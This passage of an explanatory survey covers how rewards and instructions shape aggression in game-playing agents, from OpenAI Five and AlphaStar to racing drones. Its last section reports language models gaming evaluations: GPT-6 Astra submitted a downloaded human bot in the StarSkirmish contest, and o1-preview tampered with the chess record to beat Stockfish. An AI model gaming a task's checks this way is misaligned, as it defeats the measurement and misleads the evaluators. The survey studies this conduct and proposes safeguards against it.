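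100 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ) + 100 × 0.99ᵀ = 100

whatever T is. It therefore gains nothing by attacking early, and an attack that goes wrong costs it 100. With a kill reward above 100, an earlier kill would have been worth more than a later one.

These results come from watching the agents play and from rough counts of kills, which stayed below one per game in every variant. Fanti trained the agents in each variant for 10 million steps, far fewer than related studies use, and several of the team agents got worse during the second half of training. The experiment is most useful as a warning that labels for levels of competitiveness can mislead, since changing the rule for ending the game mattered as much as changing the reward, and neither the medium nor the low level was zero-sum.

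### Fighting over scarce resources

Agents can also learn to attack when their reward has no term for the opponent. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. An apple grows back some time after an agent takes it. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Tagging a rival this way earns no reward.

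The experimenters varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out. They measured aggressiveness as the rate at which agents fired the beam while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or tagged players stayed out longer. The agents learned to obstruct each other although their designers had not rewarded it, as the racing drones did when they learned to block a rival.

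For example, suppose a player needs 10 steps to aim at a rival and tag it, and the rival is then out for 25 steps. If one apple appears every 5 steps and the two players normally share them equally, the attacker gives up 1 apple while aiming. While the rival is out, the attacker collects 5 apples instead of 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If apples are so plentiful that each player can take one every 5 steps whatever the other does, the attacker gives up 2 apples while aiming and gains nothing from the rival's absence.

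Gathering is not zero-sum, because both players can end up worse off. In the settings that Leibo and colleagues classed as social dilemmas, each player collected less when both were aggressive than when both were peaceful. Most of these settings had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, as each player also did better by attacking, whatever the other did. Players had two motives to attack, since a successful attacker could take all the apples and a peaceful player risked losing its own share.

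Competition for resources and competitive rewards are therefore separate causes of aggression, and an experiment has to vary them separately to distinguish their effects. In the calculation with plentiful apples, an agent that subtracts a share α of its rival's reward gains 5α from the 5 apples the rival misses. It should attack once α exceeds 0.4, even though it has no use for the extra apples. An experiment that tested two levels of scarcity at each of two values of α would measure both effects, but Leibo and colleagues varied only the game, not α.

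Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Those with a discount factor closer to 1 fired more, presumably because an agent must spend time aiming before it benefits from removing a rival. When apples were very plentiful, even these patient agents had no reason to attack. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving player. An agent with a small network may look peaceful because it never learned to shoot. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, probably because they became better at avoiding the beam.

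In a companion game, Wolfpack, larger networks had the opposite effect and made agents more cooperative. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint catch or widening the distance led to more joint catches. Some wolves first found each other and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Hunting together takes more coordination than hunting alone. In both games, greater learning capacity thus made agents better at the behaviour that was harder to learn, whether or not it was aggressive.

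Maisonhaute and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, keeping a resource-collecting game fixed and changing only the reward. Agents chose among sources that differed greatly in value, with rewards of up to 30 for a single unit. Agents that all received the average reward collected the most resources and earned the highest total, although one was left with the least valuable positive source. Agents rewarded only for what they collected themselves shared their total more evenly, but it was the lowest, about level with that of agents whose reward gave extra weight to the worst-off. Adding a penalty for requesting too many resources gave results in between.

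This comparison is better replicated than most, with ten training runs per reward, but it only compares individual rewards with shared ones. Their software also includes a zero-sum reward, which they did not test in this game. The experiment therefore shows the harm from rewarding agents only for their own results, but not any further harm from rewarding them for others' losses.

### Paying fighters to attack

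Designers of fighting games often want agents to play in a particular style, and they usually get it by changing the penalty for attacking or waiting. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes three agents trained for duels in the online game Blade & Soul, in which a player has three minutes to reduce the opponent's health to zero.

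All three agents received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus the change in their own health minus the change in the opponent's, with health on a scale from 0 to 10. This basic reward is zero-sum. Oh and colleagues added a penalty for every tenth of a second and another that grew with the distance between the fighters. For the defensive agent, they also weighted its own health and the opponent's in a 6 to 4 ratio.

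| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a game | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against an agent without style rewards | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The time penalties are larger than they look. With the discount factor of 0.995, a victory one minute away is worth about 0.5 to the aggressive agent, while the penalties for that minute total about 1.5. The defensive agent's games nearly always lasted the full three minutes.

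Of the three agents' rewards, the aggressive agent's departed most from zero-sum, through its time and distance penalties. If two such agents circle each other at a distance, both lose reward at every step. The defensive agent's reward isn't zero-sum either, because two defensive fighters who trade equal blows both lose reward. The styles therefore can't come from making the rewards more or less zero-sum. Under zero-sum rewards, two equally good fighters who let the clock run out also get an average of zero each. To make both of them dislike waiting, the designer has to penalize both, and the rewards then no longer sum to zero.

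The aggressive agent did best against people and worst against the program. Oh and colleagues report from interviews after the first tests that human players often need breaks between exchanges, and this agent gave them none. To make the matches fairer, they had delayed the agents' actions by an average of 230 milliseconds, about a professional's reaction time, but the delay didn't simulate fatigue. The agents also played few games against people, and in the preliminary tests the professionals chose how many to play against each agent. The results don't establish that aggression is the stronger style in general.

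The three agents trained at the same time against a shared pool of their earlier versions. In a separate test against opponents from outside the pool, the defensive agent's win rate was 75.3% when it had trained with the shared pool and 56.5% when it had trained only against its own style. The aggressive agent's win rate was about 65% in both cases. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that always attacks forces its opponents to fight back, so its games are similar whatever their style. An aggressive reward can therefore reduce the variety of games an agent learns from.

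*FightLadder* controls aggressiveness with λ, the weight on damage dealt relative to damage received. Street Fighter III and The King of Fighters '97 default to λ = 1, which makes the damage reward zero-sum. The other three games default to λ = 3, so both fighters gain reward when they trade blows. Raising λ should encourage attack while moving the rewards away from zero-sum.

Li and colleagues do not report comparing agents trained with different values of λ. They found that people could beat the trained Street Fighter II agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and timing low kicks. Overvaluing attack might well cause this weakness, but so might too little training, and the tested agents did sometimes defend when a person attacked.

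Game companies have a practical interest in this kind of control, because a training partner that wins by attacking endlessly or running away may be strong but unpleasant to play against. *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (2024) describes Shūkai, a system that plays the mobile game Naruto Mobile and has reward terms meant to make it behave as human players expect.

### Making losses and actions expensive

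If rewards for attack can make agents aggressive, extra penalties might make them usefully cautious. *MiniHedgemony*, a small student project by Wang and Soatto at Stanford University, tested this in a simplified version of a war game from the research organisation RAND. Over 20 turns, an attacker and a defender divide limited resources between competing needs. They choose their moves at the same time, and neither can see everything the other has.

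Under the game's own scoring rules, later versions of both players consistently beat earlier ones. The attacker improved about 1.8 times as fast as the defender for the same amount of training, although the defender started from a higher rating. Wang and Soatto think defence is harder to learn because it depends more on anticipating the opponent. If other games are similar, agents could look aggressive early in training partly because they become good at attacking first.

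They then tried two additional rewards, one that penalised bad outcomes more heavily and one that penalised taking actions. Both led to passive play, and many games ran out of time. In some runs the two sides learned to protect their scores together instead of fighting, as the medium-level duellists had done in the survival game. Wang and Soatto suggest that the original game already rewarded caution, so the penalties rewarded it a second time.

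The rewards penalized acting and losing more heavily, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the zero-sum property. The cause of the agents' passivity is also uncertain, since some of the apparent caution may be a failure to learn the game. Training was unstable even without the penalties, and in an earlier set-up it had collapsed before partly recovering. Wang and Soatto had set a test for agents to pass before they compared styles of play. The agents trained with penalties never improved reliably enough to pass it, and the planned analysis was left unfinished.

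## Large trained systems: their rewards and their style of play

Agents that reached expert level in fast, complicated video games mostly learned from rewards with many terms, of which winning was only one. Their designers wanted strong players, so they rarely trained a second agent to measure each term's contribution. But the published details are enough to calculate how much reward an agent received for an event, and a few comparisons change only part of the reward or only the opponents.

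### OpenAI Five's rewards

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the other side's main building, the ancient. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and both bases regularly send out small computer-controlled units called creeps. Heroes grow stronger with the gold and experience they gain by killing creeps and enemy heroes. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on a team, with a copy of the same neural network for each. In April 2019 it beat the world champions two games to none.

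Team members who knew the game chose the rewards at the start of the project and changed them little afterwards. The table gives the main ones from the final version, as Berner and colleagues list them.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Wearing down the ancient, from full health to none | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
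| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Whole team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Striking the blow that kills an enemy creep | −0.16 | One hero |

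Killing an enemy hero earns a positive total reward despite its −0.6 term, because the kill also brings gold and experience. For example, if a kill brings 250 gold and 300 experience, the hero receives 1.5 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, and the −0.6 lowers the total from 2.1 to 1.5. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), an earlier OpenAI note, confirms that the total for a kill is positive. The −0.16 for killing a creep works in the same way and leaves a total of about 0.4. This term was +0.16 in the 2018 note, so its sign changed, but killing a creep still earned a positive total reward.

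The reward for health is curved so that a hero's last points of health are the most valuable. Under the published formula, the reward falls by about 0.56 when a hero loses the first half of its health and by about 1.44 when it loses the second half. An agent therefore has reason to accept light wounds in a fight and to become more careful as its health runs down.

Heroes grow so powerful during a game that most rewards would come near the end, and training would neglect the opening. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

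0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes played. A kill after 30 minutes earns about 22% of what the same kill would earn at the start.

This scaling also makes winning more important relative to everything else as the game goes on. If the five heroes share their rewards equally, each unit of gold adds 0.0012 to every hero's reward at the start of the game, so the 5 points for winning are worth about 4,200 gold. After 40 minutes, they are worth about 32,000 gold.

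Berner and colleagues describe the reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, but point out that the guarantees of that method don't apply. The time scaling is one reason. If a hero loses health after 10 minutes and recovers it after 20, the reward for recovering it is only 60% of the penalty for losing it, so the two no longer cancel. Heroes also keep the reward for gold after they spend it, and receive a further 0.0006 for each unit they spend.

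### Sharing rewards and subtracting the other team's

OpenAI changed how much teammates shared through a setting called team spirit, τ. If a hero's own reward is ρ and its team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team average. The program also subtracts the enemy team's average reward from every hero's reward.

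Suppose one hero earns 100 gold and nothing else happens. Before time scaling, the gold is worth 0.6, which raises the team's average reward by 0.12.

| Team spirit | Hero that earned the gold | Each teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.456 | 0.036 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

The ten rewards add up to zero in every row. OpenAI (2018) explains that the subtraction was meant to keep the agents from "finding positive-sum situations". One example would be a truce in which both teams kill creeps and leave each other alone. dfarhi mentions a second benefit, that a reward for destroying towers automatically becomes a reward for defending them.

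Teammates' interests can still conflict after the subtraction. At τ = 0, if a hero takes 100 gold that a teammate would have earned, the hero gains 0.6 in reward, the teammate loses 0.6, and the opponents' rewards stay the same. All five teammates have the same interests only at τ = 1, which makes the game a contest between two sides.

OpenAI nevertheless began training with a low team spirit, because heroes learn basic skills faster when rewarded for their own actions. In small experiments, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, and agents with τ = 0.5 were fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but the experiments did not reach that stage. When they trained a second full-sized agent from scratch, they stopped before raising τ above 0.8, and the agent still won more than 98% of its games against the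 original.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports no comparable experiment on subtracting the enemy team's average reward. Because training was so expensive, the developers settled many details, including some large ones, without full tests. So OpenAI Five shows that a zero-sum mixture of rewards can produce a world-class player, but not whether the subtraction helped or made the agents attack more.

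OpenAI did test a penalty it had added to correct the agents' play. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths, called lanes, and fight whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI began assigning heroes to particular lanes during training and penalising them for leaving. When the team later compared agents trained with and without these assignments, it found that the assignments had little benefit.

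A team member discovered by accident while debugging that the shaped reward differed slightly from the goal of winning. With 128 of the network's roughly 159 million parameters set to zero, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Its shaped reward was about the same, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had not found the improvement. They could not explain why zero worked when random changes to the same parameters made the agent worse.

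### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, had a reward closer to the real goal. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a training method that aimed to maximise the win rate against a changing mixture of opponents. The extra reward terms concerned human strategies instead of gold or kills.

Each agent first learned to imitate human games. In some later games, it received a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and a reward for following that strategy. Such added rewards are often called pseudo-rewards. In other games, the agent chose its own strategy. In both cases, it received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the network that only imitated people.

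Human strategies helped with exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units usually does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. A reward for victory alone then discourages it from building aircraft again, even if they would eventually make it stronger.

Vinyals and colleagues measured what human data contributed in shorter training runs that used one map and one of the game's three factions. Their ratings are on an Elo scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

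| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Neither the penalty nor the reward for following a strategy is potential-based, so either could have led agents to give up wins to play more like people. In these runs, agents clearly gained more from trying more strategies than they lost in this way. The final system ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

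AlphaStar's designers also controlled whom the agents played. The main agents trained against themselves and past players, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Agents called main exploiters played only against the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the league, the whole group of players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that "playing to win is insufficient", because exploiters should expose the main agents' flaws instead of maximising their win rate against everyone.

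The exploiters still trained to win, but a main exploiter could succeed with a trick that worked on the current main agents and few other opponents. The main agents then faced the trick in training and could learn to beat it. In the shorter training runs, the main agents reached 1,540 Elo without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the main agents trained without exploiters.

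An agent trained only against the current version of itself reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for training against a mixture of current and past opponents. But it forgot more, as its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that also played past versions. The tests did not compare how often the agents attacked.

### Rewards that evolve to win

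In the capture-the-flag mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, players steal the flag from the enemy base and carry it back to their own. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents for this game and used a process of selection to adjust the agents' rewards (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

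The game's own points system gives a player 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and 1 for tagging any other opponent or for picking up or returning a flag. A player loses no points for being tagged or when the other team scores. An agent trained on these points therefore has no direct reason to defend its base, although it can earn points by tagging attackers there.

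Jaderberg and colleagues gave each of 30 agents its own set of rewards for 13 events. The rewards started at random sizes, but the researchers fixed their signs. An agent received a positive reward when its team did something useful and a negative one when it was tagged or when opponents picked up, returned or captured a flag. Each agent then learned to maximise its own total reward.

At intervals, the program estimated from match results which of two agents was more likely to win. A clearly weaker agent copied the stronger agent's network and rewards, and the program sometimes raised or lowered a reward by 20%. Rewards that led agents to collect flags but lose matches would therefore tend to disappear. Rewards that a designer fixes before training don't go through this check. The selection is greedy, though, because it favours whatever wins now and may discard rewards that would have worked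 better later.

Early in training, the agents received a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled in relative size. The agents defended their base more towards the end of training. The larger penalty may have caused this, but the opponents also became stronger over the same period, which would have made defence more useful.

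Agents with evolved rewards and a more complex network became much stronger than experienced human players. Agents trained by self-play on the game's own points stopped improving before they reached that level, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing.

The failure of the agents rewarded only for results is weak evidence against such rewards. All the agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and made 4,500 decisions per game, so at the start of a game, a win was worth only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value. The Dota 2 agent that did learn from results alone had a much longer horizon.

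Two groups of agents give the best comparison for the effect of evolving the rewards. Both trained in the same kind of population with the same simpler network, but one used the game's points as its rewards and the other evolved its rewards. In a test without opponents, where pairs of agents fetched as many flags as they could, pairs averaged 14 flags with the game's points and 23 with evolved rewards. The full agent, which had a more elaborate network, averaged 37. Evolved rewards therefore account for less than half of the improvement from 14 to 37, and the test measured navigation and cooperation more than fighting.

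### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

In most games an agent can attack without breaking any rules, but a racing driver who rams an opponent may be penalized or even disqualified. Sony AI therefore trained Gran Turismo Sophy, its agent for the driving game Gran Turismo Sport, with rewards for progress along the track and for passing other cars, and penalties for collisions.

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how hard it was to get the penalties right. In the first tests, the agent lost reward for every collision, including those its opponents caused. It sometimes braked too early near other cars or gave way when they approached. The researchers then trained an agent with very large penalties to see the effect more clearly. It pulled off the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and drove on alone.

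The software could detect that two cars had touched but not who was to blame, so the researchers could not simply penalise the driver at fault. If the car in front brakes a fraction of a second earlier than expected, the driver behind may be unable to avoid it. Human referees judge such cases without precise rules. The researchers considered training a program to imitate those judgements, but had too few labelled collisions. They wrote several rules by hand instead, and each time the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty.

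About a week before a public race in July 2021, agents trained with such rules pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively. The team then combined three penalties. The first was a small penalty for any contact, so that no contact went unpenalized. The second was for hitting a car from behind and grew with the square of the difference in speed, so doubling the difference quadrupled the penalty. The third, used on only one track, was for collisions that were more likely to be the agent's fault, such as swerving into a car on a straight.

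In the race, the agents committed two collision offences and received one warning, while the human drivers committed one offence. The agents narrowly missed the highest team score. After further improvements, they won a second event in October.

The penalty for any contact no longer made the agent timid. Sony AI attributes this to a better choice of training opponents and to better driving, which came from larger networks and better information about nearby cars. The same kind of penalty can therefore affect a clumsy driver and a skilled one differently, because a driver who can't pass without contact avoids the penalty most safely by not trying to pass.

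Sony AI tested the choice of opponents separately by training five agents against each of three groups, then racing them in teams of four against the October version of the agent.

| Training opponents | Result |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers | Middling scores and many collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Few attempts to race closely, and low scores |
| A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best scores and fewest unsporting collisions |

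Agents trained against aggressive opponents became timid, probably because they had learned that being near another car usually led to a crash. Agents trained only against the built-in drivers had not learned to drive around others. The third group may have had an advantage, since the October agent had trained against the same mixture of opponents and probably drove in a familiar way. But each group had five agents, so a single unusual training run is unlikely to explain the differences.

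### Speed and safety in drone racing

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race in groups of four through a course of seven gates. They varied the strength of one safety term in the reward and measured the effect.

A drone receives 1 point for each metre it flies towards the next gate. At each step, it also receives a reward for its position in the race, which is 0.01 for the leader of four drones and 0.0025 for the last. The position rewards always add up to 0.025 per step while all four are racing, so one drone can receive more only if another receives less. But in a three-lap race of about 225 metres and 800 steps, a drone receives about 225 points for progress, and leading throughout earns only 6 points more than coming last throughout.

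A drone also loses reward when it comes within 20 centimetres of another. The penalty at each step is

(λv + 1) × e^(−7d)

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and d measures the gap, from 0 at contact to 1 at 20 centimetres. With λ = 0.01 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the penalty is 1.2 at the point of contact and about 0.04 at 15 centimetres. For comparison, flying straight towards a gate at that speed earns 0.4 per step. A collision brings a further penalty, part of which also depends on λ.

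Geles and colleagues varied λ, which affects only the part of the closeness penalty that grows with speed. When they lowered it, the drones flew faster but completed less of the race on average. Raising it made the drones slower and safer. The team chose λ = 0.01, at which the drones completed more than 89% of the race. The experiment varied the strength of the closeness penalty but never removed it. It measured risk through crashes and lap times, and did not count attempts to block or pass.

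The choice of opponents also had a large effect. The chosen method drew three quarters of the opponents from earlier versions of the drone and the rest from a fixed group that included drones trained to fly alone. In simulated four-drone races, drones trained this way averaged 4.96 seconds per lap and finished more races than those trained by any other method. Drones trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds, but most of them crashed before the finish.

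Even so, the drones trained alone took first place most often, and Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these drones might be the better choice when only first place matters. The more careful drones were better at finishing, which their designers also wanted, but a reward only for winning might have favoured riskier flying.

Training with the same partners can also make an agent seem better at avoiding others than it is. Four drones that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly because each took a different line through the course. When copies of the same drone raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race. The drones had learned to avoid particular partners, and copies that chose the same line got in each other's way.

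The researchers also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the trained drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average, despite finishing every time when flying alone. Schaepper took more risks to catch up when behind, and later explained that a bad start forces a pilot to do so. The drones kept similar safety margins whether ahead or behind.

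Geles and colleagues attribute this steadiness to training with other drones, but the small reward for position may explain part of it. A drone that receives almost all its reward for progress has much less reason to gamble when behind than a pilot who cares mostly about winning, since a crash ends the drone's progress whether it is ahead or behind.

### What shaped the style of play

Observers often described OpenAI Five as a fast, forceful player. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the system ambushed enemy heroes that had advanced too far, and grouped its own heroes to attack towers before opponents could organise a response. According to the professional commentator Blitz, an earlier version for one-on-one games played so fast that human players changed their own play to keep up. The zero-sum reward could have produced this style, but so could several other features of the system.

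OpenAI Five's style changed considerably during training. Early on, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later it still relied on group fights, but it avoided them and gathered resources when it was behind. Both the 2018 note and the final paper describe rewards that subtract the other team's average, so the subtraction alone can't explain the change.

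OpenAI made more than twenty major changes to the system over the same ten months. It raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1, extended the time horizon from 60 to 840 seconds, enlarged the network, and moved to new versions of the game. The longer horizon alone could have made gathering resources more attractive, because an agent with a one-minute horizon gives little weight to the benefits of items it will buy later. Berner and colleagues say that the style is "difficult to analyze rigorously" and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

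People had also written some of the system's strategy by hand, including a script that bought items, which affect when a hero is strong enough to attack. Fast reactions may have made attacking safer. The one-on-one version responded in 67 milliseconds and the 2018 team version in about 80, while the final version took 217 on average. In Quake III, Jaderberg and colleagues found that their agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. Quick, accurate fire could easily look like aggression to an opponent.

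In comments that DeepMind published, the professional player Dario Wünsch praised AlphaStar's judgement of when to fight and when to retreat. Another professional, Diego Schwimer, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and attributed this to the way its agents had competed in a league. The league may well have been responsible, but AlphaStar also differed from human players in its reward and in how it had learned the game. DeepMind did not report showing players an agent trained without the league.

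Researchers could test whether subtracting the other team's reward makes an agent more aggressive by training several agents with the subtraction and several without it. At full scale this would take a great deal of computing, since OpenAI's second agent took two months to train even without the many changes made to the original. But OpenAI tested other training settings in runs of about a week each, at an eighth of that agent's scale. A test of the subtraction at that size would take far less computing, although it would cover only the early part of training.

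## Language models told to win: tournaments and tests

A language model can play a game that nobody trained it to play. The experimenter describes the rules in text, gives the model a way to enter its moves, and tells it to win. The game's result usually doesn't update the model's weights, so the objective comes from the instruction rather than a reward.

The model brings habits from its earlier training, in which its developer taught it to predict text, follow instructions, solve problems and avoid some kinds of conduct. If it attacks, lies or breaks a rule, the cause may be the instruction, those habits, or both. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of games when the instruction is to win, and in 55% when the instruction is only to play. The word "win" adds about 5 percentage points to a rate that was already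 high. A tournament that gives every model the same instruction can reveal differences between models, but not the effect of the instruction.

### A borrowed bot at StarSkirmish

In the StarSkirmish contest, language models write programs, called bots, that play *StarCraft: Brood War*, the predecessor of *StarCraft II*. *StarSkirmish Bench*, by the contest's organiser (McPheeters, 2026), describes a tournament in which ten models each wrote five bots. A model had one hour per bot, during which it could play practice games and read summaries of them. The 50 bots then played against one another and against nine strong bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for first place among the models.

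The reported cheating happened a week later, on 2 October 2026, during a contest with an online audience. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that GPT-6 Astra was doing badly when it downloaded and used Stardust, one of the best human-written bots. McPheeters announced that Astra's code would go back to an earlier version to keep the copied program from contaminating it, and let the model continue. The idea that Astra cheated out of frustration comes from a spectator's post, not from McPheeters.

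It's unclear how good Astra's own bot was. Kotzer reports that a few hours after the rollback, McPheeters said it could beat top bots. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes two posts from that Sunday in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid a 0–1,000 record and then answered that it could not. The posts may refer to different opponents or versions of the bot.

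IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports that the incident prompted a debate about whether Astra had bypassed the rules or been resourceful. Some reuse was legitimate, since every model could read the source code of the demonstration bots, and programmers often borrow code. But the contest was meant to measure how well a model writes a bot, and the performance of a Stardust copy mainly reflects the skill of Stardust's author.

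The scoring system could not make this distinction. On the September scale, Stardust scores 100 by definition and the weakest demonstration bot scores 0, so a model that submitted five copies of Stardust would score about 100. An honest model with a weaker bot would score lower, even though it did more of what the contest was for. A reward for recorded wins is therefore hackable in this contest, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. The StarCraft agents that let the built-in player fight for them exploited the same weakness.

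LLM Skirmish, an earlier contest between model-written programs, describes win rate as "a proxy for script quality". That description also fits StarSkirmish well, but a win rate reflects the quality of a model's programming only if the model wrote the program.

StarSkirmish also has a more familiar proxy, a score for kills and destroyed buildings. A game ends when one side has lost all its buildings, but if neither has after 60 minutes, the bot with the higher score wins. A bot that is ahead can therefore win by surviving until time runs out, even if it would have lost a longer game.

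Two weeks after the incident, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) introduced a new version in which models had no internet access. The update doesn't mention the copied bot, so the change may have had another purpose, but it does prevent models from copying bots that way. GPT-6 Astra came first among nine models in this version, but its bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, the three strongest bots written by people.

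The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra began playing them early in the hour, while its bot was still losing to them. A model that tried to maximise its wins in practice would have chosen weaker opponents and probably learned less. There were only nine models, though, and the pattern may be partly due to better programmers also choosing better practice. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 out of 100 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

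### Chess against an unbeatable opponent

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, and let them type commands on the computer that kept the record of the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 45 of 122 attempts, or 37%. In seven of those 45 attempts, the computer recorded a win for the model.

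An honest win was nearly impossible, so an agent that wanted only a recorded win had nothing to lose by trying to interfere and would have tried every time. In most runs o1-preview didn't try, so its training had either made it somewhat reluctant to interfere or left it unable to see the opportunity. The number of runs in which it tried doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also varied the instruction and found that interference depended on both the wording and the model. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, sometimes interfered without any hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, interfered only when the researchers added that normal play would not work. All four models are now old, so their rates of interference are weak evidence about current models.

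One objection is that a model told only to win hasn't been told to follow the rules. People would normally assume that the rules apply, but a model may treat the task as a computer puzzle in which any command that works is a solution. An experimenter could test this by adding an instruction to make only legal chess moves. If the model then stopped interfering with the game, the original instruction was probably unclear, but if it continued, it was breaking a rule it had been given.

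Once an agent can access the software that keeps the score, a recorded win becomes another proxy. The organiser can make the record a better proxy by keeping it on a separate computer and checking that a legal sequence of moves leads to the final position. For StarSkirmish, an equivalent check would compare each submitted program with existing bots.

In both cases the models were losing when they broke the rules or tried to, but neither case tests whether losing makes models cheat. A proper test would pit the same model, with the same access to the computer, against a weak opponent and a strong one, and compare how often it tried to cheat.

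### Lying within the rules

In Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf or Mafia, lying is part of the game. The evil players know their teammates, but the good players do not know who is on which side. Each day, the players vote on whom to execute. Each night, the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills someone. Good wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins by killing off the good team first.

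*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games between language models, with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier. That lead corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two.

In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns which players might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power would keep working after death, suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used a special ability to confirm that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team won.

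Claude Opus 5.5 also gave up a teammate when it played evil. The good players had identified the Demon, but another evil player would become the new Demon if the first one died. That player joined the calls to execute the Demon and persuaded the others that, if the game continued afterwards, they should execute the Saint, a good character whose execution makes evil win immediately.

These moves were ruthless, but the rules allow players to lie about their characters and sacrifice teammates. Reading the other team's private messages through a software fault, for example, would break the rules. A test that counts lies would score Astra's bluff at Clocktower as worse than its use of Stardust, although only the use of Stardust went against the purpose of the contest.

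In-game counts are poor guides here too. A reward for keeping evil players alive would have penalized both sacrifices. The number of kills measures hardly anything about style, because the Demon kills every night whether the team is bold or cautious, so longer games have more kills.

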